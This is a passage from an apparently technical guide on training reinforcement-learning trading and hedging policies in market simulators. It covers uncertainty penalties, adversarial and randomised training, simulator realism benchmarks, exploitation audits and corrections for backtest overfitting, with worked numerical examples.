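Resampling can't add a kind of crash that the record doesn't contain. Fitting each simulator to a different period, as Zhang and Yu did with their ten simulated traders, increases disagreement further but leaves each with less data. The simulators may also share design faults. If they all put very large orders into the same size bin, they will all predict the same wrong response to those orders.

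### Penalising uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, designed a method for training from a fixed dataset. At every simulated step, it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the simulator's error and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is never below the true error and $\beta$ is large enough, the penalised simulated value never exceeds the real value. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

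$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big[J(\pi) - 2\beta\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big],$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in the simulator. The trained policy is therefore almost as good as the best policy that stays where the simulator is accurate.

The penalty that the proof requires is too large to be practical. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99 times the transition error. An ordinary mistake in the drift of daily prices causes a transition error of about 0.01, so the penalty would be about 0.99, nearly as large as the largest possible reward. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues replace $u$ with a rough estimate, the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This estimate may be above or below the true error, so they leave $\beta$ for the user to choose.

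MOPO beat MBPO, the same method without the penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets of recorded robot movements. The exception contained many expert movements by a hopping robot. On a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100, MOPO scored 23.7 there, MBPO scored 56.0, and copying the recorded behaviour scored 111.9. In another test, a robot had to learn to jump from recordings of it running. MOPO scored 4,017, against 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded run, so the penalty doesn't always keep a policy from trying something new. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with PPO for real robots.

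MOPO needs two changes before it is useful for trading. The first is to base its penalty on disagreement between the simulators instead of a predicted standard deviation, which mostly measures volatility. In the drift example, the daily standard deviation is about 1.3%, while the uncertainty about the daily drift is only 0.025%. A penalty based on the standard deviation discourages trading in volatile markets, even when the simulator describes them well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes disagreement as the typical measure in such methods. However, disagreement misses errors that the simulators share.

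Second, the penalty has to depend on the agent's position. The developer should therefore penalise uncertainty in the agent's profit, which grows with the size of the position. In a price-path simulator, uncertainty about the next price is the same whatever the agent holds, so penalising it would lower every policy's score by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

In the drift example, this means subtracting the standard error of the drift, $s = 6.3\%$, for each unit held, so the trader maximises

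$$x\hat\mu - s|x| - \tfrac{A}{2}x^2\sigma^2.$$

The best holding is zero when the estimated drift is between −6.3% and 6.3%. If the estimate is 10% and $A = 2$, the penalty cuts the holding from 125% of capital to 46%.

MOReL, also from 2020, ends a rollout when the simulator's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The developer has to make the final reward low, because otherwise a losing policy could benefit from ending the rollout early. Yu and colleagues point out that penalizing each uncertain step is more flexible, because it lets the policy take a few such steps and then return to familiar states.

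Ending rollouts suits execution better than hedging. An execution policy can avoid unfamiliar states by placing smaller orders, but a bank that has sold an option can't avoid a market crash. If rollouts end whenever the simulated market becomes unfamiliar, the policy never learns to hedge through a crisis. For hedging, it is better to continue the rollout with pessimistic prices.

### Training against the worst case

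A robust decision process replaces the single simulator with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible markets and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P).$$

If the set contains every drift within one standard error of the estimate, the worst drift for a buyer is the estimate minus one standard error. The best holding is then exactly the one the penalty above gives.

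Distributionally robust hedging defines the set by its distance from the simulator, for example as all path probabilities within a given relative entropy. Deep hedging already does something similar. With exponential utility, minimising the risk of a result $X$ is the same as minimising its worst average loss, with a charge for moving away from the simulator's probabilities $P$:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E_P\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big] = \max_Q \Big\{E_Q[-X] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)\Big\},$$

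where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the relative entropy and $\lambda$ is the risk aversion. Similarly, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is the highest average loss possible if any path could be up to 20 times as likely as the simulator implies. A developer can choose the distance from the estimation error. One standard error in the drift, over a thirty-day hedge, corresponds to a relative entropy of only about 0.006. Like drift removal, however, these methods can't protect against a move that no simulated path contains.

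In more complicated simulators, researchers often train a second agent, the adversary, to find the worst case. Spooner and Savani did this in a hand-specified market in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The policy was a market maker that posted one buy and one sell order around the mid-price at each of 200 steps. The market had three parameters: the price drift, the rate at which orders arrived, and how quickly the chance of trading fell with distance from the mid-price.

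Researchers trained market makers with the market parameters fixed, drawn at random for each rollout, or chosen at every step by an adversary that could see the market maker's inventory and profited from its losses. They then tested each policy over 100,000 rollouts in the market with fixed parameters.

| Training | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 |
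| Random parameters | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 |
| Adversary controls drift only | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Fixed parameters, small inventory penalty | 66.1 ± 7.4 | 8.94 |

The adversary learned to push the price down when the market maker held shares and up when it was short, so the market maker learned to keep its inventory small. This lowered its average wealth by 3% and the standard deviation of its wealth by 44%. An adversary that controlled only order arrivals didn't help, because its best choice was to reduce trading whatever the market maker did. A small penalty on inventory achieved most of the benefit without an adversary and lowered average wealth by only 1.3%. A developer who already knows the main risk may therefore not need an adversary.

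Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, repeated the comparison in a richer market, where trades trigger further trades and move the price. They tested the policies in 19 versions of this market and compared the average of the worst 10% of results. Policies trained against Spooner and Savani's type of adversary did better than those trained with random parameters in only 9 of the 19 versions. The comparison somewhat favours random training, which varied six parameters while the adversary controlled three.

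The direction of prices also seems to explain much of the result. When prices rose in an otherwise standard market, the adversarially trained policy averaged 5.7 in its worst 10% of rollouts, against 2.6 for the randomly trained policy. When prices fell at the same rate, the averages were 10.7 and 15.2. The randomly trained policy tended to finish about 1.4 shares short, compared with 0.6 for the adversarially trained one, and a short position gains when prices fall. The randomly trained policy's better results in falling markets are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

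Yang and Xu's own version added a network with memory and an adversary that controlled all six parameters. It beat random training in 18 of the 19 markets, but the randomly trained policy didn't have the same memory, so the improvement may not come from the adversary. All the test parameters also lay within the training ranges.

In *Adversarial Deep Hedging*, Hirano, Minami and Imajo (2023) trained one network to hedge and another to generate price paths that made hedging as costly as possible. They tested the hedger on recorded prices of the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2022 and from 1931 to 1950, and of Brazil's Bovespa index from 2000 to 2022. They compared it with hedgers trained on Black-Scholes and Heston paths, using two types of option and five risk measures, for a total of 30 comparisons.

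The adversarial hedger had the lowest cost in 6 of the 30 comparisons, the Heston hedger in 14 and the Black-Scholes hedger in 10. Five of the adversarial hedger's six wins came from the 1931–1950 data. On the recent S&P 500 data, it cost between 0.1% and 12% more than the better of the other two. Hirano and colleagues emphasise that it came close to the others without assuming a price model, but they used Black-Scholes paths to decide which version of the hedger to keep.

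In a one-step market where the path generator controlled only the drift, training settled near zero drift and a hedge of half a share, so worst-case training also discouraged bets on drift. When the generator controlled volatility, there was no stable solution, because more volatility always hurt the hedger. In the main experiment, the generated paths became far too volatile. This did little damage for these options because their strike equalled the starting price. If every price move doubles, the payoff doubles too, and the best number of shares stays the same. For most other options, the best hedge depends on volatility, so the developer has to limit what the generator can do.

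### Varying the simulator's parameters

Training with random parameters is simpler than training an adversary. At the start of each rollout, the developer draws parameters from a plausible range and keeps them fixed until it ends. The policy then can't depend on one exact value of any parameter, but it doesn't necessarily become cautious.

The trader in the earlier impact example expects a share to rise by $0.10 and would ideally buy 100,000 shares. Suppose the developer thinks the impact cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0.5c$ to $1.5c$, where $c$ is the central estimate. Expected profit depends only on the average cost, which is $c$, so a policy that can't observe the true cost still buys 100,000 shares. A policy trained for the worst case in the same range is trained at a cost of $1.5c$ and buys 44,444.

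| True impact cost | Profit, random parameters | Profit, worst-case training | Best possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c/2$ | $6,667 | $3,457 | $13,333 |
| $c$ | $3,333 | $2,469 | $3,333 |
| $1.5c$ | $0 | $1,481 | $1,481 |
| $2c$ (outside the range) | −$3,333 | $494 | $833 |

Neither method offers a guarantee outside the range. The worst-case policy happens to stay profitable somewhat beyond it, but it too loses money once the true cost exceeds $2.25c$.

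A policy with memory can do better if it splits its order, because it can estimate the impact from its first few trades and adjust the rest. Training with random parameters rewards this behaviour. However, the policy only learns to recognise the kinds of market in the training range and may misidentify others.

Spooner and Savani set the range for both order-flow parameters at 25% on either side of the standard values. A trading firm should base its range on evidence, for example by refitting the simulator to each year of data and to resampled histories. It should also draw all the parameters from the same fit, since independent draws can combine a calm year's spread with a crisis year's volatility. Even then, the range may be too narrow. If a parameter varies independently from year to year around a stable average, next year's value still has an 18% chance of falling outside the range of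 the last ten years. A lasting change in the market makes this more likely.

### Repairing an error after a policy exploits it

When a developer finds that a policy is exploiting an error, they can try to correct the simulator. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose doing this with human judgements in RENEW, published in July 2026. A person compares two short simulated histories and chooses the more realistic one. Let $\ell(h)$ be the log of the probability that the simulator assigns to history $h$. RENEW models the chance that the person prefers $h_1$ to $h_2$ as

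$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(h_1) - \ell(h_2))}}$$

and adjusts the simulator to make the person's choices as likely as possible. This raises the probability of realistic events and lowers that of unrealistic ones. RENEW selects more of its comparisons from states where an ensemble of simulators disagrees, then updates the simulators and repeats the process. The person has to judge realism rather than success, because someone asked for the better route through a maze might choose the one that passes through a wall.

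In mazes of 20 by 20 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.9% to 94.9%, or to 93.2% when the starting states were random. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the simulator, while random selection made it worse. But each comparison contains little information. Without the focus on uncertain states, a simulator trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy it got from 1,000 real moves.

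The experiments used a program with access to the correct moves instead of human judges. They measured prediction errors but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired simulators did better. Markets would also be harder to judge than mazes. An experienced trader might notice that an order book refills instantly after a huge purchase, but no one could reliably spot a false drift of 6.3% a year by comparing two yearly price charts that typically differ by 28% because of random moves.

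RENEW also tends to miss errors that all the simulators share. A trading firm could instead show its traders the policy's most profitable simulated trades, which are more likely to exploit simulator errors. If the traders find a clear fault, such as an order book that refills too fast, correcting the rule or adding an explicit impact model is probably easier than collecting thousands of comparisons. The developer then has to retrain the policy and inspect it again, since it may exploit another error.

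### The price of caution

The drift example shows how much profit the trader gives up by using a penalty. The table gives the average real value per year of the trader's policy, after the charge for risk, with ten years of data, 20% volatility and $A = 2$.

| True drift | Drift known exactly | No penalty | One standard error | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −2.50% | −0.38% | −0.03% |
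| 5% | 1.56% | −0.94% | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 6.25% | 3.75% | 3.06% | 1.16% |

A penalty of one standard error avoids most of the loss when there is no true drift, but costs 0.69 percentage points a year when the true drift is 10%. The policies with and without the penalty perform equally well at a true drift of about 8%, so the penalty is worthwhile unless the trader has good reason to expect more than that. A penalty of two standard errors avoids little more of the loss when there is no drift and gives up most of the profit when drift is high.

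A developer shouldn't choose the strength by trying several values on the final test data, because the best result would then be partly luck. One alternative is to treat a fitted simulator as if it were the real market:

1. Generate many artificial ten-year records from it.
2. Fit a new simulator to each record and train policies in it with different penalties.
3. Measure each policy's profit in the original simulator, where the true drift and impact are known.

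The table above does the same with formulas. The developer should repeat the exercise with different true drifts, and with another type of simulator as the artificial market. Otherwise, each new simulator starts with the right structure, and the best penalty will appear smaller than it should be. The exercise is practical for a small price-path simulator but not for an order-level model that takes weeks to train.

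Setting aside real data to choose the penalty works well only if the task produces many independent results. Suppose the estimated drift is 10%, and the trader uses two more years of prices to compare no penalty with a penalty of one standard error. The holdings are 125% and 46% of capital, so chance alone typically makes the two policies' average yearly returns differ by 11 percentage points. The comparison therefore can't detect a real difference of about one point.

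A trader who combines defences can also count the same uncertainty twice. If the trader subtracts one standard error from the estimated drift of 10% and then trains against the worst drift within another standard error, the policy will hold nothing. It is better to list the main uncertainties, such as drift, volatility and impact, and choose one defence for each.

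## Testing whether simulated profits are real

Even with these defences, a policy's simulated profit may come from an error in the simulator. A developer can look for such errors before risking any money by using the tests below, which are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised facts | Simulated prices have the general features of real ones | Drift, trading costs, the size of any effect |
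| Statistical distances | Chosen statistics match the recorded data | Anything those statistics leave out |
| Train on simulated data, test on real data | Lessons from the simulator also work on real prices | Errors that this policy didn't find |
| Ranking test | The simulator puts known policies in the right order | Its ranking of unfamiliar policies |
| Exploitation audit | A deliberate search found no false profit | Errors that the search missed |
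| Final test on unused data | The chosen policy's profit is unlikely to be luck | The market's response to its orders, later changes |

An order-level simulator also needs the impact tests described earlier.

### Stylised facts

Stylised facts are statistical regularities that researchers find in almost every market. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a move of more than four standard deviations would occur about once in 63 years. Real share prices make such moves far more often, a property called fat tails. Volatility also clusters, meaning that large moves tend to follow large moves, although the direction of one day's move is a poor predictor of the next day's direction.

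Developers often use these facts as a first check. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues applied them first to their matching engine and then to the trades that TradeFM generated. A simulator that fails this check will probably mislead a hedging policy about risk, but passing is weak evidence that simulated profits are real. A false drift of 6.3% a year is only 0.025% a day, which leaves fat tails and clustering practically unchanged.

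The thresholds can also be loose. In *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), a simulator passes if its order book refills after a large purchase within roughly ten times the real recovery time. A simulator whose book refills in one second could pass even if the real book takes ten, and an execution policy trained in it would learn to buy far too quickly.

### Measuring realism with LOB-Bench

Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *LOB-Bench*, replaced these qualitative checks with measured distances. Their benchmark calculates statistics such as the spread, the time between messages and the volume at the best prices, then compares their distributions in simulated and recorded data. One measure is

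$$L_1 = \tfrac12 \sum_b |p_b - \hat p_b|,$$

where $p_b$ and $\hat p_b$ are the real and simulated shares of observations in bin $b$. It is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose the real spread is one tick 60% of the time, two ticks 30% and three ticks 10%, while the simulated shares are 70%, 25% and 5%. The distance is only 0.10, but the simulator understates the average spread by 10%. If the widest spread were ten ticks instead of three, $L_1$ would stay the same even though the mistake would cost a trader more. LOB-Bench therefore also reports the Wasserstein distance, which increases with how far apart the values are.

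The benchmark repeats these comparisons under different conditions, such as high volatility, and at different points in a rollout. It also trains a discriminator, like the one in a GAN, to tell real order books from generated ones. It then compares the average price move after each type of order in the two datasets. This average, like any average over recorded orders, doesn't isolate the effect of an order that the agent adds.

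Nagy and colleagues tested five models on Alphabet and Intel shares. The best was LOBS5, a 35-million-parameter network trained on messages from 2022. Its simulated price moves after orders differed from the real ones by an average of 2.45 ticks, compared with 126 for one of the language-model designs. The World Agent, trained on only three days of data, failed on Intel because its design assumes that a share's spread is usually many ticks wide.

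Every model's errors grew as rollouts got longer. Even for LOBS5, the discriminator's score on Alphabet was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Generated spreads for Alphabet were also too narrow early in the day and didn't widen enough when volatility rose. A policy trained on such data would pay too little in simulation to trade at the most expensive times.

No fixed list of statistics covers every way a simulator can differ from a real market. For example, *Neural Estimation of Irreversibility in Real and Simulated Limit Order Book Paths* (2026) measures how differently an order book behaves when its history runs forwards and backwards, which benchmarks like LOB-Bench don't test. A simple simulator calibrated to real data did not reproduce the real value, even though it had exactly the right number of events each day.

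### Why better predictions may not train better policies

A simulator that predicts the next step more accurately does not necessarily produce better policies, as Lambert, Amos and colleagues showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Developers fit the model to maximise the likelihood of recorded data but use it to maximise reward, a problem they called objective mismatch. So the common assumption that a simulator closer to reality will produce better policies, expressed in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), can fail when "closer" means better at predicting the next step.

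Suppose two simulators predict 1,000 recorded messages. Simulator A gives each of 999 ordinary messages 1.01 times the probability that B does, while B gives the one message that follows a very large order seven times the probability that A does. Relative to B, A gains 999 × ln 1.01 = 9.9 in log-likelihood on the ordinary messages and loses ln 7 = 1.9 on the other, so it predicts better overall. An execution policy may still learn more from B, because it depends heavily on what happens after large orders.

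Lambert and colleagues fitted 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running robot, and used each to plan actions. On data from successful runs, models that predicted better tended to earn higher rewards. On data covering the full range of states, there was no clear trend. They then took one pole-balancing model and altered only its last layer to make the controller fail. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a model can have a damaging error that doesn't lower its prediction score, but it doesn't show that ordinary fitting often produces such errors.

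In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the mismatch to model exploitation. They address it by training the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey several other remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and treat the best way to fit a model as unresolved.

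In more recent robotics research, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, 2026) trained policies for highway driving and for taking an object from a person, using eight models of human drivers and six of people handing over the object. None of the standard realism scores they tested reliably identified the model that trained the best policy. Selecting models by the average difference over hand-picked features, such as speed and acceleration, gave the best one for driving but the worst one for the handover.

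Realism still mattered somewhat, as policies trained against drivers who accelerated at random did poorly. But three neural driver models that crashed in 45% to 63% of runs produced some of the best driving policies, perhaps because those policies met more difficult situations in training. Jiang and colleagues tested every policy against other fitted models instead of real people, so their results don't show which simulator is best for real traffic. The results do support choosing a simulator by the policies it produces as well as by its realism scores.

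### Training on simulated data and testing on real data

The most direct way to test whether simulated profits are real is to train a policy in the simulator and run it on recorded data that the developer used for neither the simulator nor the policy. Those data should come from a later period than the data used for training. If a developer fits the simulator to 2015–2025 and tests on 2024, the simulator may already have learned that year's pattern of rises and falls. The same problem arises with a large pretrained simulator if its training data include the test dates.

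The result needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the same algorithm trained directly on the older recorded data or a simple rule like delta hedging. If the simulator-trained policy beats neither of these, the simulator has added nothing for this task, however realistic it looks.

All the policies should run on the same days or orders. Suppose the cost of an order varies with a standard deviation of 20 basis points, and two policies' costs have a correlation of 0.95 on the same orders. A developer needs about 640 shared orders to detect a difference of 0.5 basis points in average cost at two standard errors. If each policy runs on separate orders, the developer needs about 12,800 for each.

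A simulator with visible errors can pass this test. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) studied two real changes to Amazon's inventory policy. Its simulator got total deliveries wrong by 12% to 13%, even when given the actual demand. The researchers used the simulator to train a network to forecast deliveries under the new policy. In one deployment, the network's errors were 8% to 21% lower than those of a network trained on real data from earlier policies, and in the other they were 45% to 67% lower.

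The simulator helped because it could show how the new policy would behave, which the old data could not. A trading firm has the same reason to simulate. But the result is less reassuring for trading, because training rewards a trading policy for exploiting profitable errors in the simulator, whereas the Amazon network only made forecasts and had no such reward.

### Comparing rankings

In a ranking test, the developer runs a fixed set of policies, such as a few simple rules and some older trained policies, both in the simulator and on held-out data, then compares the two rankings. The figures in this example are yearly returns in percent.

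| Policy | Held-out data | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Average absolute error | – | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Simulator A is much more accurate on average, but it reverses the ranking of the best two policies. A developer who relies on it will choose policy 2 and earn one percentage point less a year. Simulator B still leads to the right choice, although it overstates the profit from every policy by two percentage points.

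Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement. It is the number of policy pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For simulator A it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the simulator had reversed only the worst two policies, which would not have changed the developer's choice. The developer should therefore also calculate the regret, which Jiang and colleagues define as the loss from choosing the simulator's top policy instead of the best one, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies. Here it is (6 − 5)/(6 + 2) = 0.125.

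The held-out ranking is uncertain too. If the standard error of the difference between policies 1 and 2 is 1.5 points, simulator A's order may be right.

*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) shows that a simulator's rules for filling orders can affect how policies rank. Xue ran 12 policies, five using signals from language models and seven using classical rules, on identical artificial price paths. The study ranked them by Sharpe ratio first with nearly ideal fills, then with delays, partial fills and price impact. The rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings was 0.82 in calm markets (95% interval 0.48 to 0.94) but only 0.21 in volatile ones (0 to 0.52). The intervals overlap slightly, so the difference between calm and volatile markets is uncertain.

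Much of this instability comes from the short test, which had only 12 trading decisions per run. In volatile markets with ideal fills, a policy that allocated money at random ranked fifth. Rankings by total return were steadier, with a tau of 0.70 in volatile markets. A developer should check that the held-out data can separate a good policy from a random one before blaming the simulator for a poor match.

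Fill rules also affect profits in more realistic simulators. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) built an order-book simulator designed to produce realistic costs and profits. They found that profitability was highly sensitive to execution settings, so it is worth repeating the ranking test with several plausible fill rules.

Even perfect agreement covers only the policies in the set. A newly trained policy may trade in states that none of them visit, so the next test deliberately searches for such states.

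### The exploitation audit

In an exploitation audit, the developer tries to make as much false money as possible.

1. Train an agent only to make money in the simulator. It starts with nothing to hedge, as in the zero-position test for false drift, and has no penalty for uncertainty. Repeat this with several algorithms and random seeds, because one search may miss an error that another finds.

2. Sort its trades by simulated profit and look at the most profitable ones. The developer should record the market state, the order size and what happened next. If 1% of the trades earn most of the profit, those trades deserve the closest attention.

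3. Run the same trades again from the same states with new random numbers. The most profitable trades in any sample are partly lucky. If the profit disappears in fresh rollouts, it was luck within the simulation and not an error that a policy can rely on.

4. Find similar moments in the recorded data and make the same trades there, after costs. The developer should fix the definition of "similar" before looking at the results.

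Suppose the agent buys after sharp falls and earns an average of 30 basis points per trade in fresh rollouts. The held-out record contains 40 similar falls, after which the same trade earned an average of 2 basis points, with a standard deviation of 60. The standard error is 60/√40 = 9.5, so the simulated profit is about three standard errors above the held-out average. This is good evidence of a false recovery in the simulator. With only 12 similar falls, an average of 10 basis points and the same standard deviation, the difference would be 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be noise.

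Replay works less well for profits that depend on how the market reacts. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes the assumption that the market doesn't react as mild when the replayed orders make up 4.5% of trading volume, but strained at 6.9%. If the most profitable trades are large, or depend on the book refilling quickly, the developer needs the impact and round-trip tests instead.

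The developer should also audit the intended policy during training. At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and measures its Sharpe ratio on fresh rollouts and on the same year of held-out data. The table shows two possible patterns.

| Policy updates | Simulator | Held-out data, exploitation | Held-out data, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
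| 200 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 800 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,600 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

When an agent exploits the simulator, the gap between simulated and held-out profit typically widens as training continues. Simulated profit keeps rising while held-out profit levels off and then falls, as happened with the swimming robot in the previous section. Ordinary noise makes the gap move up and down without a trend, in a pattern that differs between training runs. A gap that is present from the start and stays about the same size suggests that the simulator omits a cost, or that the test year differs from the years used to fit the simulator.

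A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so a single held-out figure is nearly useless. Comparing checkpoints on the same days is more precise. If their daily returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.45, so the fall from 0.8 to −0.4 is 2.7 standard errors. This somewhat overstates the evidence because the developer picked out the peak after seeing the results. The same fall should therefore appear in several training runs before anyone relies on it.

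### When the held-out data stop being held out

Choosing a checkpoint, a penalty or a simulator by its held-out results favours lucky policies, just as training favours policies that the simulator overestimates.

Suppose a developer tests 100 independent policies with no skill on one year of data each. Their measured Sharpe ratios will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, and the highest will be about 2.5 on average. With four years of data, the highest will still be about 1.25 on average. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 portfolios, and acknowledges that testing them on held-out data doesn't remove the inflation that comes from picking the best of many.

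The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for the number of policies tried. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) calculates it as

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR} - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - m_3\widehat{SR} + \frac{m_4 - 1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right),$$

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-g)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1N\right) + g\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

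Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, $T$ is the number of days, and $m_3$ and $m_4$ are the skewness and kurtosis of its returns. $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $N$ is the number of policies tried, $V$ is the variance of a measured Sharpe ratio (roughly $1/T$), and $g$ is about 0.577. $SR_0$ is the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ policies without skill would reach on average.

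For 100 policies and one year of normal returns, $SR_0$ is about 2.5 in yearly terms. If the best policy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5, its deflated value is about 0.5, so it did no better than luck would predict. To reach the usual requirement of 0.95, it needs a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 4.3 with one year of data, or about 1.9 with five. If the returns have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20, as a strategy that sells options might, a Sharpe ratio of 4.3 over one year gives a deflated value of only 0.89.

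This requirement is stricter than it looks, because the best of 100 policies with no skill exceeds 3.3 only 5% of the time, and 4.3 far less often. A firm that demands 0.95 will therefore reject many policies that have some skill.

The hardest part is counting $N$. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that it is often unclear which looks at the data count as tests. In policy training, every checkpoint, seed, penalty and simulator version that the developer scores on the held-out data should count, even if it is discarded. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* logged 545 trials, and its test covered 139 days. This gave one of its strategies an $SR_0$ of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 annualized, far above the Sharpe ratio of any of the strategies.

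Counting every trial can overcorrect for luck, because similar policies tend to get similar results. If 100 checkpoints come from five training runs and the checkpoints within each run behave almost identically, the best of the 100 resembles the best of five, which without skill averages about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups similar trials and counts the groups instead. A developer can report the result for both counts, since the right answer usually lies between them.

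The deflated Sharpe ratio suits profit-seeking policies better than hedges. For a hedging policy, the developer can measure the daily advantage over a benchmark such as delta hedging and apply White's Reality Check, which resamples the results of all the policies together and checks how often the best one would look as good by chance. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) reviews this test among several older corrections.

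The safest approach is to set aside a final period of data that nobody looks at until the policy is fixed, then test on it once. A single test needs no correction, but the period must still be long enough to distinguish skill from luck. Over one year, a policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only a 16% chance of scoring above 2, which is two standard errors from zero. The developer should also run this test in a second backtesting program, because *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that a strategy can pass every such correction and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another program.

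### Why a small transfer gap is weak evidence

A developer may also compare a policy trained only in the simulator with one whose training included some real data. Equal performance may not mean that the real data added nothing, as Tran and Yu (2026) explain in *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?*

Their study concerns transfer between shares rather than from a simulator. They trained execution policies on recorded orders for 954 Nasdaq shares from 2019 and tested them on 1,964 other shares from 2020–21. The transfer gap was the cost of such a policy minus the cost of one whose training data also included the test shares. For policies that received prices, sizes and times in ordinary units, the gap was −0.001 spreads per share. These policies cost 0.017 spreads more than policies whose inputs were scaled to each share's usual trading, even though the gap suggests perfect transfer.

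The gap missed this loss because each test share made up only about one part in 2,000 of the comparison policy's training data. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number $x$. Its loss is $(x-1)^2$ on most of the training data and $x^2$ on the test share. If the test share makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, training minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)(x-1)^2 + \varepsilon x^2,$$

which gives $x = 1-\varepsilon$. A policy that never saw the share uses $x = 1$ and loses 1 on it. The comparison policy loses $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or 0.999 when $\varepsilon$ is 1/2,000. The gap is 0.001, although the best policy for that share would lose nothing.

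Tran and Yu found the same pattern in tests where they knew the right answer. In artificial markets, the gap was 0.012, while the policies lost 0.077 by using the wrong units. On a pendulum swing-up task, the gap was −0.008 and the loss was 0.578. The gap did reveal the problem in artificial markets whose scales were outside the training range, because the comparison policy could then recognise the new markets and treat them differently.

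The same arithmetic applies to simulators. The hedging experiment in the first section used about 51 million simulated paths, while ten years of prices contain about 2,500 overlapping 60-day windows. If those windows were added to the training data, they would make up 0.005% of the total and barely change the policy, even if the simulator were badly wrong. A fairer comparison gives the real data a large share of the training, for example by sampling them as often as the simulated paths. Tran and Yu also recommend comparing alternatives trained and scored in the same way. Here, that means comparing policies from several simulators, all tested on the same held-out data.

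## Moving the policy to market data and live trading

Before a policy trades with real money, a developer can run it unchanged on recorded prices from a later period than the simulator's data. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) tests an option-hedging policy this way, and its results show how the assumptions of the simulator that trained a policy can affect its behavior on market data.

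### A simulator-trained hedge on S&P 500 options

The agent has sold a call on the S&P 500 with a strike close to the current index level. For 60 trading days, it hedges with the index and a second call that expires later. It needs the second call because the index alone can't offset the sold call's sensitivity to volatility, called its vega. The standard rule, delta-vega hedging, is to hold enough of the second call to cancel the vega, then enough of the index to cancel the remaining exposure to the index price.

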